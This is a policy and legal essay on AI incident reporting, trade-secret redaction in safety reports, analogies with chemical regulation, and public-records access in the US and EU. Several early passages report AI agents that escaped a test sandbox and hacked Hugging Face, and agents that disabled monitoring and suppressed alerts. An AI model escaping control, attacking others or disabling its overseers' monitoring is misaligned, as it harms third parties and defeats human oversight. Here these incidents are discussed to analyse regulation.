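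The remaining possibility is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena, writing within weeks of the break-in, thought each element was arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means of solving the task without hiding anything. The test was meant to elicit hacking skills in a closed environment, and apparently was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to show, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured.

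They may be a little too pessimistic about that last element. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without human oversight and escape from a developer's control, and the July agents did both. A state lawyer could argue that such an incident is about as clear a warning of disaster as one gets. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one company's servers falls far short of killing 50 people. The developer makes the first decision and could reasonably decide either way.

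Others have read the law as not applying. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. Outsiders cannot use a public-records request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because incident reports are exempt.

A later discovery fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If agents did this in ordinary use, they would be subverting the developer's monitoring outside any test, but the state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

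Even a mandatory report would have given California little information, because it needs to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI noticed the breach and whether there had been earlier signs. On the last two points, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can meet the deadline and still report long after the incident occurred.

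Developers can keep more from the public through a gap in a reporting duty than through a trade-secret claim. When a developer redacts a published document, readers can see that something is missing and usually get a reason, and the developer must keep the original. An incident outside the reporting definition involves no visible redaction, stated reason or duty to keep a record. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The count is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. But OpenAI did not need trade-secret law to keep the other 50 or more from the public, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish incidents.

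### Compliance and enforcement so far

Before SB 53 took effect, AI companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that the companies were "basically already doing these things". The legislature had said much the same in its findings, but added that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. For the leading companies, the law mainly made their voluntary promises enforceable.

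In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. A developer that had promised less would not have faced this complaint, so a law that relies on developers to write their own rules gives them a reason to promise less.

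California sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state may still be able to use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices. That law's penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how many violations a court counts. The older laws also let the state seek remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not provide, including the surrender of profits and court orders to change how OpenAI works.

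In its investigation, California also used subpoenas to seek evidence that SB 53 does not provide. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, while his office continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

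OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified.

SB 53 would not justify those redactions, because its redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes. OpenAI would need another ground, such as the trade-secret privilege in state law or an objection that the subpoena was too broad. The state says it still lacked the evidence it wanted about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the material, since a judge can require OpenAI to produce documents under a protective order.

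In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### The threat from federal law

Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law that regulates AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. A state law generally stays in force despite such opposition unless an act of Congress or a valid federal rule overrides or conflicts with it. An executive order has set up a federal regime for frontier models, which the law firm Crowell's note *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as voluntary. A developer can normally follow that regime and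 a mandatory state law at the same time.

SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could override it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Because AI companies sell to the US government, the contract exception could matter sooner, though an ordinary confidentiality clause might not create a strict conflict.

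All three laws also let developers choose to follow a federal standard instead. A state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with the state's rules. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits. New York requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they send it to the federal authorities. California doesn't require these copies, so a developer that followed a federal standard there could lawfully stop sending its incident reports to the state.

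## Who decides whether a claim of secrecy is justified

In California, a developer that blacks out part of a safety report decides for itself whether the redaction is justified. Other laws leave the decision to an official, or list in advance the information that nobody may claim as a secret. The choice mostly affects what the public can read, since an official who rules on a secrecy claim has to see the information first.

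### Four designs and their costs

Suppose the invented company publishes its risk report but removes the score of 71% and the passage about the safeguard that fails one time in five. If the company alone decides whether these removals are justified, no one else reviews them. This places no burden on the government and almost none on the company, and the full text stays with the company. But readers cannot tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result, and the company has a strong incentive to settle doubtful cases in its own favor.

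A law can instead make the company give reasons. Its staff then have to spend time explaining what a rival could do with the number 71, which may persuade the company to drop its weakest secrecy claims. But if nobody checks the reasons, the company can attach the same paragraph to every redaction. California, New York and Illinois take roughly this approach, and no official there has a duty to assess the reasons developers give.

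Under official review, an agency reads the passage the company wants to withhold and the company's reasons, then approves or rejects the claim. The agency needs staff who can tell an original testing method from a standard one. The company risks the agency leaking the secret or wrongly rejecting a valid claim, and no appeal can make published information secret again. The EU has a limited form of this review, because the Commission can demand that a company substantiate its claim once it opens formal proceedings.

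The legislature can also exclude some safety information from secrecy. If it excluded scores on biological-risk tests, the company could not withhold its 71% score, no matter how useful it would be to a rival. Developers would know the rule before they began testing, and no official would have to work out what a secret was worth. But legislators would have to choose the categories before knowing which results will matter, and a company with a genuine secret in one of those categories would lose it.

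### Hattingh's criticism of the state bills

In September 2025, Hattingh reviewed AI safety bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. All four, as drafted, let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, even if the redactions made the published document incomprehensible. A company could hide information that was only arguably secret, because nobody would test the claim. It could also hide a genuine trade secret that the public needed to understand a danger. Better policing of false claims would not prevent this, because the claim would be true.

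The drafts outside California let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document, but they didn't require anyone to ask or specify what the state could do with it. The Illinois and Michigan drafts also proposed annual audits, though Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to decide close trade secret questions. The laws that New York and Illinois eventually passed are weaker in one respect, because neither expressly lets officials demand the unredacted text.

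One of the two remedies Hattingh proposed is a public-interest limit. A developer could not use trade secrecy to redact anything "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, but could still redact it on another ground, such as national security. Legislatures could add specifics, for example by letting developers keep model weights secret but requiring them to describe their testing techniques.

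The other remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general for review. If the attorney general objected, the developer could argue its case and suggest another way of telling the public what it needed to know, and would then publish an updated document. States could make these reviews mandatory or optional. Hattingh considered the public-interest limit the more important remedy, partly because it would affect how much secrecy developers could reasonably expect.

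The most obvious objection is cost. Hattingh answers that the limit would apply only if the state contested a redaction or the developer itself concluded that the public needed the secret, that no safer description would do, and that no other ground for redaction applied. This is a fair answer for developers, but the state would still have to pay people to read the redactions before it knew which ones to contest.

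The reviewers would also need technical expertise. An attorney general's office mostly employs lawyers, and few of them could tell whether a rule for retrying failed laboratory tasks was new. Hattingh suggests that an independent administrative body could do the reviews instead, but it would have to compete with developers and evaluators for specialists.

Developers might also respond by writing less down. Hattingh reassures them that they would keep significant freedom over what to include in a safety document and how to frame it. That freedom would also let them avoid review, since a one-sentence summary like the invented company's contains nothing to redact. The company might even tell its staff to keep scores out of the internal report. No documented case supports this prediction, but a procedure that covers only redactions clearly gives developers an incentive to leave information out.

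### What happened with chemicals

The United States has tried versions of all four designs in regulating chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. EPA sees the whole notice, so disputes about secrecy concern who else may see it.

Before 2016 the company effectively decided. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of these notices contained information the company claimed was confidential. EPA generally had to honor a claim unless the company withdrew it or the agency's lawyers ruled against it. EPA lacked the resources to challenge claims widely and contested only about 14 a year, nearly all of which the companies withdrew.

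The 95% figure counts any notice with even one confidential item, so it does not show that companies hid most of what they submitted or that their claims were false. An EPA study in 1992 had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims, but the agency had no later data. The withdrawals are better evidence of unjustified claims, although EPA chose to challenge claims it already suspected. Those claims concerned health and safety studies, which the U.S. Code (2005) already excluded from protection. Companies had continued to mark such material confidential, so somebody still had to enforce the exclusion.

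Congress rewrote the rules in 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*, a company must claim secrecy when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information and that no other federal law requires publication. It must also have reasonable grounds to believe that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position and that rivals could not readily reverse-engineer the information. A company official must certify all this. The company must also substantiate most claims, except those covering categories such as manufacturing processes, customers' names and exact production volumes.

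A company that keeps a chemical's identity secret must supply a generic name that the public can see instead. The name must describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable without revealing the secret.

EPA has 90 days to rule on a claim, and the claim stands if it misses that deadline. It must review every claim to keep secret the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. EPA meets the second requirement by reviewing every fourth submission that contains such claims. If it rejects a claim, it must give written reasons and normally wait 30 days before releasing the information, during which the company can go to court.

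Claims that need substantiation generally last ten years, and a company can renew them any number of times if it shows a continuing need. The first claims began to expire on June 22, 2026. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a guide to claims for confidential business information (CBI), explains that a claim lapses without further notice if the company does not request an extension. If EPA is late with its own notice or review, it will not release the information until that step is complete. The National Law Review extrapolated from EPA's first list that more than 3,000 submissions a year would contain expiring claims. In 2005, industry representatives told GAO that having to reassert claims after five years or more would not be disruptive.

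At first, official review changed very little. Of the cases it received up to June 2019, EPA approved 523 in full, split its decision on 34 and denied 15, according to figures reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Companies could still appeal ten of the denials. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, complained that EPA had explained 608 approvals with the same sentence, which stated only that the submission met the legal requirements.

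EPA was much stricter in later reviews. Its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to April 1, 2025. Of 10,693 final decisions, EPA approved all the claims in 6,483 cases (61%), denied them all in 3,042 (28%) and split the remaining 1,168. Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. In about four in ten of the decided cases, then, the company had failed to justify at least one claim. EPA may have denied some of these claims because of poor paperwork, so the share of information that was never secret is probably lower.

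Review has also been slow. EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review, although its other totals imply only about 7,500. Either number is high for a process with a 90-day deadline, even if some cases fall under a separate deadline, which EPA extended by two years to February 2026.

The burden on companies looks small by comparison. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), the rule that sets out the current procedures, estimated its total cost to everyone affected at about $273,000 in the first year and $46,000 a year after that. These figures exclude the cost of duties already in the statute.

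### Safety studies that nobody can claim as secret

The 2016 reform kept the exclusion for health and safety studies. The exclusion covers studies of chemicals already on the market and of some other chemicals, along with the information underlying those studies. A company can still protect details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.

The main dispute has been over what counts as part of a study. EPA's 2023 rule excluded some information from the definition, such as the submitting company's name, the names of laboratory staff and marketing plans. The Environmental Defense Fund wanted the definition to cover the entire document. The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), holding that the agency could exclude information that does not bear on a chemical's effects on health or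 the environment.

The chemical industry won a different point in the same case. Importers and customers sometimes report a chemical by a code number without knowing what it is. Under EPA's rule, the chemical's identity could lose its protection if one of these firms failed to claim and substantiate it, even if the manufacturer had done so properly. The court struck down that part of the rule. An AI law would need a similar safeguard, so that an outside evaluator or business customer filing its own report could not forfeit the developer's secret by failing to claim protection for it.

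The Act also requires EPA to disclose even a valid secret if it determines that disclosure is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk. EPA may not consider cost when making that determination. The company normally gets 15 days' notice, but none if the harm is imminent and substantial.

### Telling the treating doctor

If a factory worker collapses after breathing fumes, the doctor may need to know what was in them. In a medical emergency, the federal Hazard Communication Standard for workplaces requires the manufacturer or employer to tell the treating clinician the secret ingredient immediately. The company can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards.

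The Toxic Substances Control Act places a similar duty on EPA. In an emergency, the agency must give the information to a treating doctor, nurse, poison-control agent or first responder who requests it on reasonable grounds. The company can require a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement, but these can come after the disclosure. Outside an emergency, a treating doctor or nurse must provide both before receiving the information and may normally use it only for the stated need. The criminal penalties for leaking do not apply to a clinician who tells a patient what is necessary for diagnosis or treatment.

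Under both rules, the clinician learns the ingredient's identity but the public does not, and no one has to decide first whether it is really a trade secret.

The victim of an attack by an AI system would be in a similar position to the doctor. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform's security staff urgently needed details of how the agents worked. Those details might also be useful to a competitor or another attacker. A law modeled on the rule for clinicians would require the developer to give the victim the details as soon as it knew of the attack, and would let the developer settle the confidentiality terms later.

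### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators can often disclose a chemical's hazard without revealing a trade secret. EPA can publish a finding that a substance damages the liver and still protect the process for making it. But an AI score depends on how the testers drew out the model's ability, so the evidence readers need to interpret the 71% overlaps with the method a rival would copy. If an AI law excluded all "underlying information" from secrecy, as the chemicals law does for safety studies, the company could lose protection for its testing software and its 400 questions.

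Publishing AI evaluation results can also be more dangerous than publishing toxicity studies. Details of an unfixed weakness in a safeguard usually give an attacker more practical help than a toxicity study gives a poisoner.

EPA's timetable would not suit AI either. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a 90-day review of a redaction about 5.1 could have ended after 5.2 came out. Most testing methods would probably lose their value before a ten-year term ended.

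An AI regulator would have fewer secrecy claims to review than the EPA. About 25,000 cases became subject to EPA review in less than nine years, whereas few companies train frontier models, so the regulator could read every redaction. Each redaction would be harder to judge, though, because the field has few settled testing methods to compare it with.

### The ruling in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*

The February 2025 case *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a person known as CK could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. CK wanted to know how the company had arrived at the score.

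Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in CK's case, a company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the individual may see, so CK had no automatic right to everything. Margoni and King (2026) add in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that national law may not decide the matter in advance by always putting trade secrets first.

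The court also held that simply sending someone an algorithm is not an adequate explanation. It might be more useful to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Similarly, a company could publish thousands of safety evaluation transcripts without making it any clearer whether its safeguards work.

Margoni and King want the AI Office to take a similar approach. Providers would have to prove each claim of secrecy, the authorities would give reasons for their decisions, which courts could review, and the public would get an account it could understand even where the information stayed secret. They also rely on *Antea Polska*, a 2022 ruling on public contracts. The court held that when a bidder claims part of its bid is a trade secret, the public body must assess the claim itself and, as far as possible, disclose the essential content in a neutral form.

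Margoni and King's argument is stronger for summaries of training data, their main subject, than for evaluation results. The AI Act requires providers to publish those summaries, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights, and CK had a legal right to an explanation. Members of the public have no comparable right to a developer's evaluation results, so an authority would have less to weigh against the developer's interest in secrecy. Margoni and King also warn that limited administrative capacity could become a bottleneck, roughly as has happened at the EPA.

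### A model clause

An AI law could give a regulator EPA's power to review secrecy claims, but it would need shorter deadlines and a narrower exclusion. It would also have to stop developers from avoiding review by leaving results out. The draft below assumes that a developer must publish a risk report for each new model.

> The developer must record the result and conditions of every test its risk report relies on, and must send the regulator the full report and these records in confidence. The published report must state whether the model crossed each of the developer's thresholds, the scores and thresholds behind that conclusion, and the existence and frequency of any known safeguard failure. The developer may not withhold these as trade secrets. It may redact any other trade secret if it explains to the regulator what a competitor would gain from the secret and publishes the most informative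 substitute that does not reveal it. The regulator must rule on each redaction within 30 days and give reasons. It must reject a redaction if the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk and no substitute would suffice. The redaction stands until the regulator rules and any court challenge ends. An approved redaction lasts two years, and the developer may apply to renew it. The developer may delay publishing any information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, but the regulator must review the delay every 90 days.

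For the invented company, the regulator would receive all six items in full. The public would get less.

| Item | Can the company withhold it as a trade secret? | What the public would read |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | No | The model fell below the biological threshold |
| Score on the biological-risk test | No | 48% without preparation, 71% with it, and the score that would have crossed the threshold |
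| Method of drawing out ability | Yes, for the parts that rivals lack | The model had laboratory software and could retry failed tasks |
| Held-out test questions | Yes | The number of questions, their subject and who wrote them |
| Training compute | Yes, for the exact figure | A range |
| Unresolved safety failure | Not its existence or frequency; the notes on failed fixes, yes | A known attack succeeds one time in five, and the company has not fixed it |

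It is doubtful that the score was a trade secret, but under paragraph 2 nobody would have to settle that question. The description of the split-request attack would fall under paragraph 6, because the reason for withholding it is that disclosure would be dangerous. That reason would largely disappear once the company had fixed the weakness. The company might also ask to delay disclosure of the one-in-five figure, arguing that it would encourage attackers to look for the weakness. The regulator would have to judge whether that danger was real or just an excuse.

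Like the chemicals law, paragraph 4 leaves a redaction in place if the regulator is late in ruling, because publication can't be undone. A slow regulator could keep the public waiting for a long time. But the information in paragraph 2 would not have to wait for a ruling, so a backlog would do less harm than it does at EPA.

A company that must publish its scores has a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Better drafting of the clause's secrecy rules would not fix this, so the clause would work only alongside a separate duty to test properly, like the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

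## Public access to results that a government holds

A journalist who cannot get a risk report from a developer can request it from a government that has a copy. Public-records laws in the United States and the EU don't require people to explain why they want a document. A rival developer has the same rights under these laws as a newspaper or a campaign group, so an agency that releases a report to one of them in effect releases it to everyone.

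In the United States, most results that a company has kept private will probably stay private, and an agency often decides this by promising secrecy long before anyone requests them. EU law leans more toward disclosure by default, but nobody has yet tested it on AI results.

### A request under the Freedom of Information Act

Suppose the invented company has given its risk report to a federal agency that promised to keep it secret, and a reporter requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency has 20 working days to answer, though many agencies take far longer. It must release the report unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any parts it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

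Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information "obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential. The D.C. Circuit reads "trade secret" narrowly, as something like a formula or process used to make a product. The company's testing method might qualify. A test score would not, but it is almost certainly commercial information because it describes a product the company sells. The agency therefore mainly has to decide whether the score is confidential.

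The Supreme Court made it much easier to show that information is confidential in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. Since 1974, courts had usually treated such information as confidential only if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm, and the Supreme Court dropped that requirement. Baker Botts explains that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The Court did not decide whether information could be confidential without that assurance.

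The hypothetical company's published conclusion fails this test, and the rest of its report probably passes. It was doubtful that the safeguard's failure rate was a trade secret, but under *Argus Leader* the agency doesn't have to consider why the figure is valuable.

The reporter's best reply relies on a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which allows an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Courts have disagreed about what this adds to Exemption 4. In 2019 a federal court in Washington, D.C. required the government to explain how disclosure would harm the company's business. A federal court in California held the same year that the loss of secrecy was itself the harm, an interpretation that gives the amendment almost no effect on Exemption 4.

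If the Washington court is right, the one-in-five failure rate becomes harder to withhold. In a 2010 case about Defense Department reports on quality problems at two aircraft manufacturers, the D.C. Circuit held that unfavorable publicity did not count as competitive harm, though revealing a manufacturing process could. The D.C. Circuit was applying the old test, but a court might make the same distinction when it asks what harm an agency can foresee. The company's notes on its failed fixes would then stay secret, but the agency might have to release the failure rate.

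### The Trade Secrets Act and notice to the company

The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold documents but do not themselves forbid it to release them. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) removes most of that freedom. Officials who break it can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The D.C. Circuit treats the Act as covering at least everything that Exemption 4 covers, so an official generally cannot publish an exempt evaluation score, even if they think the public should see it.

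When the Act prohibits disclosure, the agency can also argue that the 2016 amendment does not require it to foresee any harm. If a court fully accepted this argument, the harm rule would be almost irrelevant to companies' information.

A 1987 executive order generally requires an agency to notify a company and consider its objections before releasing material the company has marked confidential. If the agency still intends to release the material, it must explain why and give the company time to sue. A reporter whose request is denied can also sue, but has to argue about a document without having read it. Courts partly compensate for this by requiring the agency to provide a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld document and gives the legal grounds for withholding it.

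The result changes if the government ran the test itself. In 2010 the Second Circuit ordered the Federal Reserve to release records of its emergency lending to banks, reasoning that the Federal Reserve had created the information about its own loans rather than obtained it from the borrowers. An agency that tests a borrowed model likewise creates the score, so a requester could argue that Exemption 4 doesn't cover it. The agency could still redact anything that revealed what the developer had told it in confidence, such as how to turn off the model's filters.

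### Voluntary results and compulsory ones

Before 2019, protection from public disclosure depended heavily on whether a company had given the government its information voluntarily. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a campaign group sought safety reports that a nuclear industry body had voluntarily given the regulator on condition that it keep them secret. The D.C. Circuit protected the reports because the industry body did not customarily publish such material. Companies legally required to hand over information still had to show that disclosure would cause competitive harm or damage the government's ability to get reliable information.

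*Argus Leader* largely removed that difference from the definition of "confidential". The difference survives mainly in how a company gets its assurance of privacy. A volunteer can refuse to hand anything over until the agency agrees to keep it secret. A company under a legal duty has to accept whatever the law offers, and if the law announces that the agency may publish the results, the company has little basis for expecting secrecy. (Whether publication might then be a taking of its property is a constitutional question.)

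In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that broad promises of transparency from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing did not amount to saying that confidential information would become public, according to Baker Botts. A passengers' group had asked the FAA for the technical documents behind its decision to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after two crashes killed 346 people.

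A legislature can also exempt whole categories of records from disclosure in advance. California exempts developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and Congress did the same for documents the Federal Trade Commission obtains by compulsion.

### The federal testing framework

The main dispute over federal AI testing records concerns a voluntary program. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

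The order also called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government would choose those partners together. The government's access would be subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which are close to a written assurance of the kind *Argus Leader* describes. The order says it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

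Some observers doubt that the program is voluntary in practice. A legal note on Mondaq suggests that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage may make participation close to mandatory. Developers may also feel less free to decline because of an export-control directive that the Commerce Department issued ten days after the order. The directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30.

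On August 3 the White House said its AI framework was complete, but would not describe the contents or say who had seen them (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft and sent joint comments.

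### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on August 7. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry share information about software flaws. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued and asked the court to speed up the agencies' response.

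The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The pages showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month. In a letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that accompanied the letter.

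| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government documents) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

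The letter argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". For Exemption 3, it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by November 6.

Some of the grounds for withholding look open to challenge. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official reportedly said that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark may be compatible with an Exemption 1 claim, because an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter procedures, but a judge would probably still want an explanation.

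Exemption 5 protects internal government documents, particularly advice given before a decision. The draft executive order fits that description much better than a finished framework that officials have discussed with companies. The 2015 Act also seems hard to apply to rules that the government wrote itself.

The government uses Exemption 4 only to withhold the names of the trusted partners, which it says come from confidential customer lists. A customer list is ordinary commercial information that a developer would want to keep from its rivals. But these messages record whom the government cleared for early access, a decision that was at least partly its own even if the names came from the developers.

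### Secret rules and secret results

None of Protect Democracy's requests asked for a company's test results, and the complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. If the group won completely, the public might learn how the government reviews models, but not how any model scored. Whatever the outcome, the court would not decide whether scores are exempt from disclosure.

A developer's private score can be its confidential business information, but the government's own rules cannot, because the government did not obtain them from anyone. Officials need some other reason to hide the rules, such as the danger that a developer will train its model to pass a test it has seen in advance. That danger is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but a poor reason to hide who runs the tests or what kinds of model the framework covers.

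In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that some details should stay classified but argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators are competent or the results are sound. Secret rules may also favor insiders. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

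The government has also become more secretive about results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A Senate letter that month praised the unit's open findings as a benefit to the whole field and mentioned its published comparisons of Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

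A FOIA request for those reviews would test the argument that a score from a government-run evaluation is not "obtained from a person". It would raise the question of companies' secrets much more directly than Protect Democracy's case does.

### Requests to the EU

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right of access to documents held by the European Commission. The right covers documents that the Commission has received from others, including the model reports that developers send to the AI Office. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

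Under the Regulation, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an inspection or investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 in the United States has no such balancing test. The Regulation's exception for public security has none either, so the Commission must refuse access once it shows that disclosure would undermine public security.

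If it is not obvious whether a document should be released, the Commission must consult the company that supplied it. The company can object and go to court to stop a release, but it has no veto.

### The medicines judgments

In two judgments of January 22, 2020, the Court of Justice ruled on companies' attempts to keep safety evidence secret. *PTC Therapeutics* concerned a clinical study report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and *MSD Animal Health* concerned toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The companies had submitted the reports to the European Medicines Agency when they applied to sell the products, and they sued after the agency decided to release most of the contents.

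The companies argued that the agency should have presumed the reports confidential as a class. EU courts allow such presumptions for some files, including those in merger and cartel cases, and an institution that relies on one need not examine each document. The Court held that using such a presumption is optional, so the agency could examine the reports individually. A company that wanted a passage withheld had to explain how releasing it would specifically harm the company's commercial interests. The risk of harm had to be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

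In *PTC Therapeutics*, the agency itself had removed some details before release, such as batch numbers and how the company measured the drug's concentration. Readers could see what the study found without getting everything a competitor might copy.

### Applying the judgments to AI results

A company uses a model report, like a clinical study report, to persuade a regulator that the risks of its product are acceptable. If the AI Office followed the medicines agency's approach, the invented company would have to justify keeping each passage secret. It could explain fairly easily what a rival would do with its sample questions or its rules for retrying failed tasks, but this would be harder for the score of 71%, particularly once the model was on sale. The Commission could withhold the details of the split-request attack on public security grounds.

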